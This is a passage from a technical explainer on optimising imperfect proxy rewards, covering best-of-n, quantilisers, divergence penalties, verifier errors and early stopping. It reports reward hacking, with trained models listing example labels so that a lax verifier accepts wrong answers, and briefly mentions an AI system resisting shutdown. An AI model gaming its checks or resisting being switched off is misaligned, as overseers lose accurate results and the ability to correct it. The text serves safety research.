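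| True value at position u | n = 1 | n = 5 | n = 20 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 12u⁴(1 − u) | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 1 − 12u⁴(1 − u) | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 1 − u | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

In the second row, true value peaks at 4 or 5 draws, and harm begins only after 20. In the third row, taking 2 to 19 draws does harm, but taking more than 20 is an improvement. Khalaf and colleagues call this pattern "reward grokking".

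Their experiments focus on the rise and fall of true value. In one, a language model produced 60,000 responses to a single prompt, and the proxy equalled true value except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true value. Even a small faulty region can matter. If it contains the top 5% of responses, best-of-14 returns one of them about half the time, and best-of-50 about 92% of the time.

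Khalaf and colleagues compared best-of-n with *soft best-of-n*, which also draws n candidates but picks among them at random, favouring higher proxy scores by an adjustable amount. With the fault in the top 5%, the best setting of soft best-of-n gave about 10% more true value from around 50 draws than ordinary best-of-n with the same number of draws. This gain doesn't mean that ordinary best-of-n had fallen below the base model.

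They also tested *best-of-Poisson*, which draws a random number of candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. True value again rose and then fell. This is weak evidence about optimisers in general, because best-of-Poisson differs from best-of-n only in that the number of candidates is random. When proxy scores are evenly spread, its output distribution is also almost the same as that of a KL-penalised maximiser.

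In a more realistic experiment, proxies with 44 million parameters learned from a larger reward model's preferences, sometimes with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Each proxy then chose among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where true value rose and then fell as selection increased, tuning the amount of selection recovered the peak. Where any selection lowered true value, the best setting left the base distribution unchanged. Tuning requires true scores for a sample of responses. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm also assumes that true value changes direction at most once, which the four-output counterexample shows is not always true.

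### Errors that help, do nothing or harm

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of outputs, but policy gradient depends on their scores and on how often the model already produces them. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* therefore classifies a proxy's errors by their effect on how quickly true value rises during policy gradient training.

An error is usually *benign* if the wrongly scored answer still scores below the starting model's average. Training lowers such an answer's probability whether its score is slightly or far too low. The exception is an error on the best answer, because training then makes that answer less likely.

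Errors on answers that the starting model almost never gives are also benign, at least for a while. The paper proves that such errors barely change the course of training if the answers are rare enough, but the probability they must stay below shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. An overrated answer with a probability of one in a million may be harmless in a short training run and still ruin best-of-n with several million draws.

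An error in the proxy can be *beneficial* if it lowers the score of a mediocre answer that the model gives more often than the best one. In the paper's simplest setting, the log-odds weight of each answer changes at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its score and the current average score.

| Answer | Starting probability | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
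| Mediocre | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Best | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

If we train on true value, the average starts at 0.25. The mediocre answer's weight grows at a rate of 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14, and the best answer's at 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0075. The model therefore learns to give the mediocre answer, which leaves little weight for the best one. If we train on the proxy, the mediocre answer gains nothing and the best answer's weight grows from the start.

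Solving these equations approximately gives the average true value at three times, in the equations' own units.

| Time | Trained on true value | Trained on the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| 80 | 0.59 | 0.93 |

Whether the error is beneficial depends on how long training runs. The proxy appears much worse than the true reward if training stops at time 12, but better if it continues until time 80. There is no harm at either time, since true value stays above its starting level in both columns. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that training on the true reward can stall around a mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time.

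The same mechanism explains why overrating a bad answer can be harmful even when the proxy still ranks the best answer first. The paper's practical lesson for designers is that giving partial credit can slow training if the starting model gives partly correct answers much more often than fully correct ones.

The proofs assume a simple kind of policy, a single prompt and exact calculations of the direction of improvement, none of which holds for language models in practice. In the paper's experiments with language models, evaluation methods based on its categories usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but their correlation with those results was sometimes still weak.

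### The same proxy with different starting models

Razin and colleagues compared several reward functions on one language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used a publicly available reward model as the true reward and trained five proxies on different mixtures of preferences. They also made a reward function that ranks every answer correctly but shrinks the differences between scores. The table includes two of the five proxies. Accuracy is the share of pairs of the language model's own answers that each function ranks correctly.

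| Reward used in training | Variance under the starting model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66% |
| Proxy trained on none of them | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Correct ranking, shrunken differences | 0.111 | 100% |

As the theory predicts, a proxy that ranked outputs correctly but shrank the reward differences between them raised true value significantly more slowly than less accurate proxies did. Where a proxy outperformed the true reward, it did so in the first couple of passes through the training prompts. With longer training, true value stopped rising sooner under the proxies than under the true reward, and it sometimes fell.

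The order would change under best-of-n, because a perfectly accurate ranking is always optimal for that method, however small the differences between scores. The same reward function can therefore be one of the worst choices for a short policy gradient run and the best possible choice for best-of-n.

After one pass, the gain in true value correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the reward under the starting model and at −0.28 with the reward's accuracy on the model's own answers. These figures come from only a handful of reward functions, one of which Razin and colleagues designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation may not hold in general.

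In another experiment, they used four publicly available reward models to train several starting models from the Pythia and Llama families. The reward model that raised true value the most differed between starting models. The reward model with the highest variance raised the proxy score the most for every starting model, but it was inaccurate, and true value did not rise to match.

To prove that such reversals are possible, Razin and colleagues consider two good answers and two proxies, each of which gives a high score to only one of the answers. A starting model that almost never gives the first answer learns very slowly from the proxy that rewards that answer, but may learn quickly from the other proxy. A different starting model can reverse the result. These comparisons measure how much true value increases, so a "worse" proxy here is slower but not necessarily harmful.

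### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Many developers now train language models with automatic verifiers, which compare an answer with a known solution or run code against tests. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study verifiers that accept every correct answer but also some wrong ones. They cite a task in which a model should infer a general rule from labelled examples. Trained models often listed each example's label instead, and the verifier accepted these lists because it checked only the labels.

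The proxy here is the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and true value is the share that are correct. Both can rise while wrong answers become more common among the accepted ones. The following figures are invented.

| | Accepted | Wrong among those accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| Midway | 80% | 40% | 48% |
| End | 90% | 60% | 36% |

Correctness falls when the shift towards wrong answers lowers it more than the rise in acceptance raises it. Moya and colleagues count any such fall as reward hacking, even if correctness stays above its starting level.

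They identify two pressures on the share of wrong answers. First, training reinforces accepted answers in proportion to how often the model gives them, so wrong answers receive more reinforcement as they become more common. Second, a change that makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones may, as a side effect, favour accepted wrong answers even more, for example if both kinds of accepted answer share a format. Depending on the model, this side effect can instead lower the share of wrong answers and outweigh the first pressure.

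In an experiment with a language model, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell. A correction based on checking whether some accepted answers were actually correct reversed the decline.

No one could have detected the decline from the training record alone. Moya and colleagues prove that if correctness affects training only through the verifier, the prompts, answers and rewards look the same whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. A developer who sees acceptance rise from 50% to 90% can't tell from these data whether correctness has doubled or collapsed. The proof assumes that nothing outside the record helps to judge an answer. In practice, a person reading an answer can often see that it lists labels instead of stating a rule.

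### From the optimisers tested to every optimiser

One harmful run shows that a proxy is harmful under some optimiser, but runs alone can't show that it is harmful under every optimiser in a class if some are untested. In the third row of the table of four shapes, best-of-2 to best-of-19 all do harm, but best-of-100 raises true value from 0.60 to 0.89. In the second row, the same 18 optimisers all raise true value, but best-of-100 lowers it. Adding more optimisers to an experiment helps most when they search in different ways. Karwowski and colleagues' two methods both approximate the steepest route, so their agreement is little evidence about an optimiser that takes a different route.

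Even the claim that optimising a proxy does harm under some optimiser depends on how true value is measured. In the language-model experiments of Gao, Khalaf, Razin and their colleagues, a reward model provided the measure. Proxies trained on that model's judgements can reproduce its mistakes, such as a bias towards long answers. An optimiser that exploits such a mistake raises both the proxy score and the measured true value, so the experiment records an improvement where people might see harm.

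## Which optimisers limit the harm when the proxy's errors are unknown?

A designer rarely knows where a proxy's errors lie, but can still choose an optimiser based on what it guarantees for every error of a stated kind. An optimiser that always returns the starting point does no harm under any proxy, but it also does no good. Optimisers that move only a limited distance from a base distribution offer more useful guarantees, which depend on how we measure that distance.

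### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantiliser* as a safer alternative to a full maximiser. It ranks the options in a base distribution by proxy score and draws at random from the top fraction q. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, gives the example of a maximiser that has to make money on the stock market without accounting for whether it causes a crash. If the base distribution consists of trades that people might make and q is 0.01, a quantiliser instead picks at random from the most promising 1% of those trades. With q = 1 it samples from the whole base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a full maximiser over the options that the base distribution can produce.

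Let the cost of an option be any quantity that is never negative, such as the damage it does. The quantiliser divides the base probability of each option in the top fraction by q, so that the probabilities again sum to one, and gives every other option a probability of zero. (An option that straddles the boundary gets whatever is left.) No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so

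expected cost under the quantiliser ≤ expected cost under the base distribution ÷ q.

Suppose one ordinary trade in a million causes a crash, and a crash does 1 unit of harm. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks at random from the most promising 1% of ordinary trades, so its expected harm per trade is at most 100 times one in a million, or 0.0001 units. It reaches that limit only if all the trades that cause crashes are in the top 1%. A full maximiser has no such limit, because if the most promising trade causes a crash, it will choose that trade every time.

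The bound holds for every proxy and every non-negative cost, including costs nobody has thought of, because the derivation uses only the ratio of new to old probabilities. But the bound only limits harm and does not rule it out, as Wahi's five outputs show.

| q | True value, proxy A | True value, proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (base) | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| 0.5 | 0.617 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.793 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.685 | 0 |
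| 0.01 | 0.250 | 0 |

With proxy A, a quantiliser does harm only if q is below about 1.6%, and its best result is better than best-of-n's best (0.680). With proxy B, it always returns the worthless output a if q is 0.5 or less. At q = 0.5, this only doubles the probability of output a, which the base distribution already produces half the time. If we define loss as the shortfall from a true value of 1, the base distribution has an expected loss of 0.69. The bound on the quantiliser's expected loss is twice that, 1.38, which is above the highest possible loss and so doesn't limit the harm.

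### What the bound needs from the base distribution

The bound is useful only if the base distribution is already safe, which may be true of human actions but not of randomly generated computer programs. A safe base can also limit the benefit. If only one in a billion of the plans people might propose would cure a disease, choosing such a plan reliably requires a q of about one in a billion, and the bound allows expected harm up to about a billion times that of the base distribution.

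Benefits can't offset costs in this calculation. Suppose that, through long chains of consequences, half of all ordinary actions prevent a distant storm and the other half cause one. The average effect is zero, but the expected cost is half a storm per action. A quantiliser with q = 0.5 might keep exactly the actions that cause storms.

The bound also weakens when a quantiliser makes many separate decisions. Suppose an operator opens each of two valves independently on 1% of shifts, and a flood happens only if both are open, which is once in 10,000 shifts. If the proxy favours opening each valve, a quantiliser that decides about each one separately with q = 0.01 always opens both, which makes a flood 10,000 times as likely. A quantiliser that draws from the top 1% of pairs of decisions would make a flood at most 100 times as likely, or once in 100 shifts, but it has to plan both decisions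 together. If the total damage is just the sum of the damage from each decision, deciding separately still increases expected damage by at most a factor of 1/q.

*Quantilization*, a wiki page on the idea, calls it more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### When is a quantiliser the best choice?

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes true value as the proxy score plus an unknown remainder. The base distribution consists of human demonstrations, and the remainder averages at least −k over them. If the proxy never underrates an option, the remainder is never positive, and Taylor's theorem guarantees that

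average true value ≥ average proxy score − k/q.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee. If a strategy makes some option 1/q times as likely as it was for the demonstrators, the harm could reach k/q, because that option might cause all of it. Among strategies that make no option more than 1/q times as likely, the quantiliser has the highest average proxy score. A strategy that sometimes picks an option the demonstrators never chose has no guarantee.

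For example, suppose the proxy scores of the demonstrations are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and k is 0.02.

| q | Average proxy score | Largest possible cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.40 | 0.575 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 2.00 | −1.005 |

The base distribution's true value is at most 0.50, so the quantiliser with q = 0.2 is certain to improve on it by at least 0.30. This guarantee requires an upper limit, k, on the proxy's average error under the base distribution. If k were 0.2, the same quantiliser would guarantee only −0.10.

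The result changes if the proxy can underrate options. Suppose the remainder is never below −c but has no upper limit. A large bonus on an option the quantiliser never picks could then offset a loss of c on every option it does pick. A full maximiser has the same worst-case loss and a higher proxy score, so its guarantee is better. Carey shows that if the remainder has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation of the demonstrations has any guarantee.

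Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed proxy. In one, a car between two hills had to reach a finishing line quickly, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but the proxy rewarded leaning forwards. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, but doing so lowered true value.

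In all three tasks, an agent trained to maximise the proxy got a high proxy score and a low true value, and the quantilisers did better. But the hopping task was the only one where a quantiliser, with q = 0.01, clearly outperformed imitation of all the demonstrations. In the other two, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation, so they did harm relative to the base distribution. One of these was the pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

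This gap may exist because Carey's quantilisers only approximated the one in the theorem. The theorem assumes that the quantiliser can draw from the true top fraction, but Carey's were neural networks trained to copy a few good demonstrations. The pinball data contained 380 games, so the top 1% was only about four games.

### Best-of-n has a similar bound

Best-of-n can return an option only if it appears among the n draws. The chance of this is at most n times the option's base probability, so best-of-n multiplies the expected value of any non-negative harm by at most n. Best-of-100 therefore has the same bound as a quantiliser with q = 0.01.

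The factor is nearly exact for rare options with the highest proxy score. In the five-output example with proxy A, best-of-8 returns output e with probability 3.9%, and the bound is 8 × 0.5% = 4%. At n = 87, the probability is 35% and the bound is 43.5%.

For the same bound, the quantiliser gets a slightly higher proxy score, as Taylor's optimality theorem implies. If we rank the options from 0 to 1, the quantiliser with q = 0.01 returns options with an average rank of 0.995, compared with about 0.990 for best-of-100. But best-of-n is easier to run because it doesn't require working out where the top 1% begins.

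The bound for best-of-n gets weaker as n grows, so it offers little protection to someone who keeps adding samples.

### Errors confined to a range

Another guarantee limits how much the proxy's average error can change. Wahi considers errors confined to a range of width M, for example M = 0.2 if every error lies between −0.1 and 0.1. For any optimiser and any proxy with such errors,

change in average error ≤ M × √(KL divergence ÷ 2).

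The proof uses two bounds. Changing the distribution can shift the average of a quantity with range M by at most M times the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence.

If M is 0.2 and the divergence is 0.5 nats, the average error changes by at most 0.2 × √0.25 = 0.1. So if the average proxy score has risen by 0.3, true value must have risen by at least 0.2. If the proxy has risen by only 0.05, true value could have fallen by up to 0.05.

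The bound can be tight or very loose, depending on where the errors are. The table applies it to best-of-2 in the five-output example.

| | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the range of errors | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.141 | 0.165 |
| Largest change in average error that the bound allows | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Actual change | 0.005 | 0.23 |

If errors are unbounded, M is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy that moved only 0.0003 nats greatly raised the average proxy score.

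Even when errors are bounded, a limit on KL divergence protects only weakly against rare disasters. A divergence of 0.5 nats is enough to raise the probability of an event from one in a million to about 5%. A quantiliser with the same divergence has a q of about 0.61 and can raise that probability to at most about 1.6 in a million.

### Chi-squared penalties

*Chi-squared divergence* (χ²) penalises large increases in the probability of rare options much more heavily. To calculate it, divide each option's new probability by its old one, average these ratios under the new distribution, and subtract one. If an option's probability rises from one in a million to 5%, its ratio is 50,000, and it adds 0.05 × 50,000 = 2,500 to the divergence. The policy that moved only 0.0003 nats has a χ² divergence of about 100 million.

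The matching bound also holds for unbounded errors if their standard deviation under the base distribution is finite. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error changes by at most √χ² times this standard deviation.

Laidlaw and colleagues use χ² divergence to guarantee an improvement in true value when the proxy and true value have a known correlation, r, under the base policy. To see why this is possible, measure both in standard deviations from their base averages. The proxy then equals r times true value plus a remainder whose standard deviation is √(1 − r²). The remainder's average can rise by at most √(1 − r²) × √χ², so any rise in the proxy beyond that must come from true value:

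rise in true value ≥ (rise in proxy − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) ÷ r.

In the five-output example, proxy A has a correlation of 0.93 with true value. The table gives the guarantee for best-of-n in ordinary units.

| n | Guaranteed change in true value | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.12 | +0.17 |
| 8 | +0.30 | +0.37 |
| 32 | +0.17 | +0.18 |
| 87 | −0.08 | Just below 0 |

The guarantee is quite close to the truth here, and a designer who chose n to maximise the guarantee would have stopped long before best-of-n did harm. Proxy B has a correlation of −0.43 with true value, so it is not a proxy under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

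To use the guarantee, a designer has to estimate the correlation by judging the true value of some ordinary outputs. This is easier than judging every output an optimiser might find, but rare errors can still distort the estimate. For example, output e appears once in 200 draws. A sample without it would suggest a correlation of about 0.95 instead of 0.93, which would make the guarantee too strong.

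For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend applying the penalty to visit counts instead of action probabilities. A driver who takes one unusual turn changes only one action but may spend the rest of the day on unfamiliar roads. A penalty on actions would be small because only the turn changed, whereas a penalty on visit counts would also reflect where the driver went afterwards.

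They tested both kinds of penalty in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in training a language model on human feedback. Maximising the proxy alone reduced true value below the base policy's in every case. Penalties on visit counts gave better results in all of them, and χ² divergence was often better than KL divergence and less sensitive to the penalty's strength. Exact visit counts are unavailable in large environments, so they trained a separate network to estimate the divergence. The theoretical guarantee doesn't cover errors in that estimate.

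### A pessimistic sampler

Huang and colleagues apply a χ² penalty to choosing among a language model's answers. Their sampler is *pessimistic*, meaning it gives less weight to high scores on answers the base model rarely produces. It draws many answers and accepts or rejects each one so that the accepted answers follow the penalised distribution.

The penalty limits how much more common any answer can become. If the sampler maximises the average score minus β/2 times the χ² divergence, the ratio of an answer's new probability to its original one rises linearly with its score above a cut-off. With a KL penalty, the ratio rises exponentially. For scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, an answer can become at most 11 times as common under the χ² penalty, but up to about 22,000 times as common under a KL penalty with the same β.

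Each extra draw makes best-of-n a stronger optimiser. For the pessimistic sampler, extra draws only bring the results closer to a fixed target distribution, and β sets how far that target is from the base. Huang and colleagues can therefore prove that the pessimistic sampler's performance doesn't deteriorate as n grows, whereas best-of-n eventually overoptimises. They also show that best-of-n can match the best possible guarantee with a well-chosen n, but only under a stricter condition on how often the base model gives good answers.

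Despite the proof, the sampler is not safe with every proxy. If β is too small for the proxy's errors, the fixed target may be worse than the base distribution, and more draws will only bring the sampler closer to that target.

### Does accuracy on the training data protect against every optimiser?

Developers usually train a proxy on examples and check that its average error is small. Huang and colleagues proved that this can't protect any method completely. For every method of choosing answers, there exist a true value, a proxy with a given average squared error, and a rival policy, such that the method falls short of the rival by at least

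¼ × √(coverage × average squared error).

*Coverage* is the average ratio of the rival's probabilities to the base model's. If the rival always gives the same answer, and the base model gives that answer once in 10,000 draws, coverage is 10,000. If the average squared error is 0.0001, which means a typical error of 0.01, the shortfall is at least ¼ × √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 0.25.

This is because the proxy could be wrong about the rare answer by a full point and correct about everything else, and the average squared error would still be only 1 × 1/10,000 = 0.0001. So a designer who knows only the average error can't tell whether the rare answer is excellent or worthless. A method may miss the best answer by avoiding it or get the worst by choosing it. The shortfall is measured against the rival policy, so it is an ideal loss and not necessarily harm.

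Suppose there are finitely many options, and each has probability at least p under the training distribution. If the proxy's average absolute error on that distribution is ε, its error on any single option is at most ε/p, and an optimiser that fully maximises the proxy loses at most 2ε/p in true value compared with the best option. So for any fixed data distribution that includes every option, a sufficiently accurate proxy limits the harm from every such optimiser. The order of the quantifiers matters again, because the accuracy needed depends on p.

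But no single level of accuracy is enough for every data distribution. Suppose ε is 0.001, true value ranges from 0 to 1, and an option with true value 0 appears once in every 2,000 examples. A proxy that scores this option at 2 and every other option correctly has an average error of 2/2,000 = 0.001, yet every full maximiser chooses the worthless option.

Language models are much closer to the second case. They can produce so many texts that the rarest have almost no chance of appearing in the training data. If p is one in a billion, the average error would have to be at most 5 in 100 billion to keep a full maximiser within 0.1 of the best option.

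### Changing the proxy

The guarantees so far assume a fixed proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell instead suggest updating it repeatedly. At each stage, the proxy covers only two features, the one that adds the most true value per extra unit of resources and the one that adds the least. The optimiser trades one off against the other and leaves all other features unchanged. They prove that, if Compactness holds, this process converges to a state with the highest attainable true value.

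Suppose true value is x + y + z, no feature can fall below zero, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ ≤ 28. The world starts at (4, 3, 2), with a true value of 9.

| | State | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (4, 3, 2) | 9 |
| Maximise x + z with y fixed | (3.32, 3, 3.32) | 9.64 |
| Maximise x + y with z fixed | (3.17, 3.17, 3.32) | 9.66 |
| Limit of further updates | (3.22, 3.22, 3.22) | 9.67 |
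| Maximise x + y throughout, with z free | (3.75, 3.75, 0) | 7.51 |

In the last row, a proxy that omits z and is never updated does harm, while a series of incomplete proxies approaches the best state.

Neth objects that the method requires the knowledge that the proxy was meant to replace. Any feature may need to enter the proxy at some stage, so the designer must be able to measure all of them. The designer must also know how true value responds to each feature to find out which ones add the most and the least. The optimiser has to hold constant the features left out of the proxy, which is difficult if nobody can measure them. Requiring good results on several proxies at once has a similar weakness, because they may all omit the same feature.

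### Stopping when things get worse

Chill optimisation requires knowing only whether true value is rising or falling. The people in charge maximise a proxy until true value starts to fall, then stop, look for a better proxy and begin again. If they can see a fall at once and can always stop, the loss is limited to a single step, however bad the proxy's errors are. Early stopping in reinforcement learning doesn't require observing true value, but the designer has to supply a limit on the proxy's error.

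Early stopping doesn't guarantee any improvement, because true value may fall from the first step. It can also end optimisation too soon. Under reward grokking, true value falls and later rises, so someone who stopped at the first fall would miss the rise.

Neth mainly worries that it can be hard to tell whether true value is rising or falling, since it may depend on features nobody can measure. Effects can also be delayed. If a policy lowers true value by 2 points a month and people notice only after six months, they lose 12 points before they stop. Other events can also lower true value, and stopping the optimiser is then a mistake if it was raising true value.

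Stopping must also be possible. Neth mentions that there may be legal and institutional reasons for continuing with a failed policy, and that an AI system may resist being switched off, but considers that problem more tractable than constructing the right proxy for every state.

### Aiming for enough

An *aspiration-based agent* receives a target for the proxy and tries to meet it, not exceed it. In the earlier example of the university department, research success peaks at 15 papers a year, so a target of 15 would stop the staff at the peak. But whoever sets the target has to know roughly where that peak is. If the dean set it at 30, the result would be the same as with a full maximiser.

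A moderate target also does not determine how the agent meets it. Suppose the target is an average score of 0.6 on proxy A in the five-output example, where the base distribution has a true value of 0.309.

| How the agent meets the target | True value |
|---|---|
| Output c 75% of the time, otherwise a | 0.675 |
| The distribution closest to the base in KL divergence | 0.571 |
| Output e 60% of the time, otherwise a | 0.060 |

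All three average exactly 0.6, but the last does severe harm. The target rules out some extreme behaviour, such as returning e every time, but it gives no reason to prefer c to e. An agent that meets the target by staying close to the base distribution does much better here, although its safety also depends on that distribution.

If designers set the target at a level that people have often reached in the past, they need to know only that things were acceptable at that level, not where true value peaks. But past experience covers only the ways people reached that level. A department that used to publish 15 careful papers a year can meet the same target with 15 careless ones.
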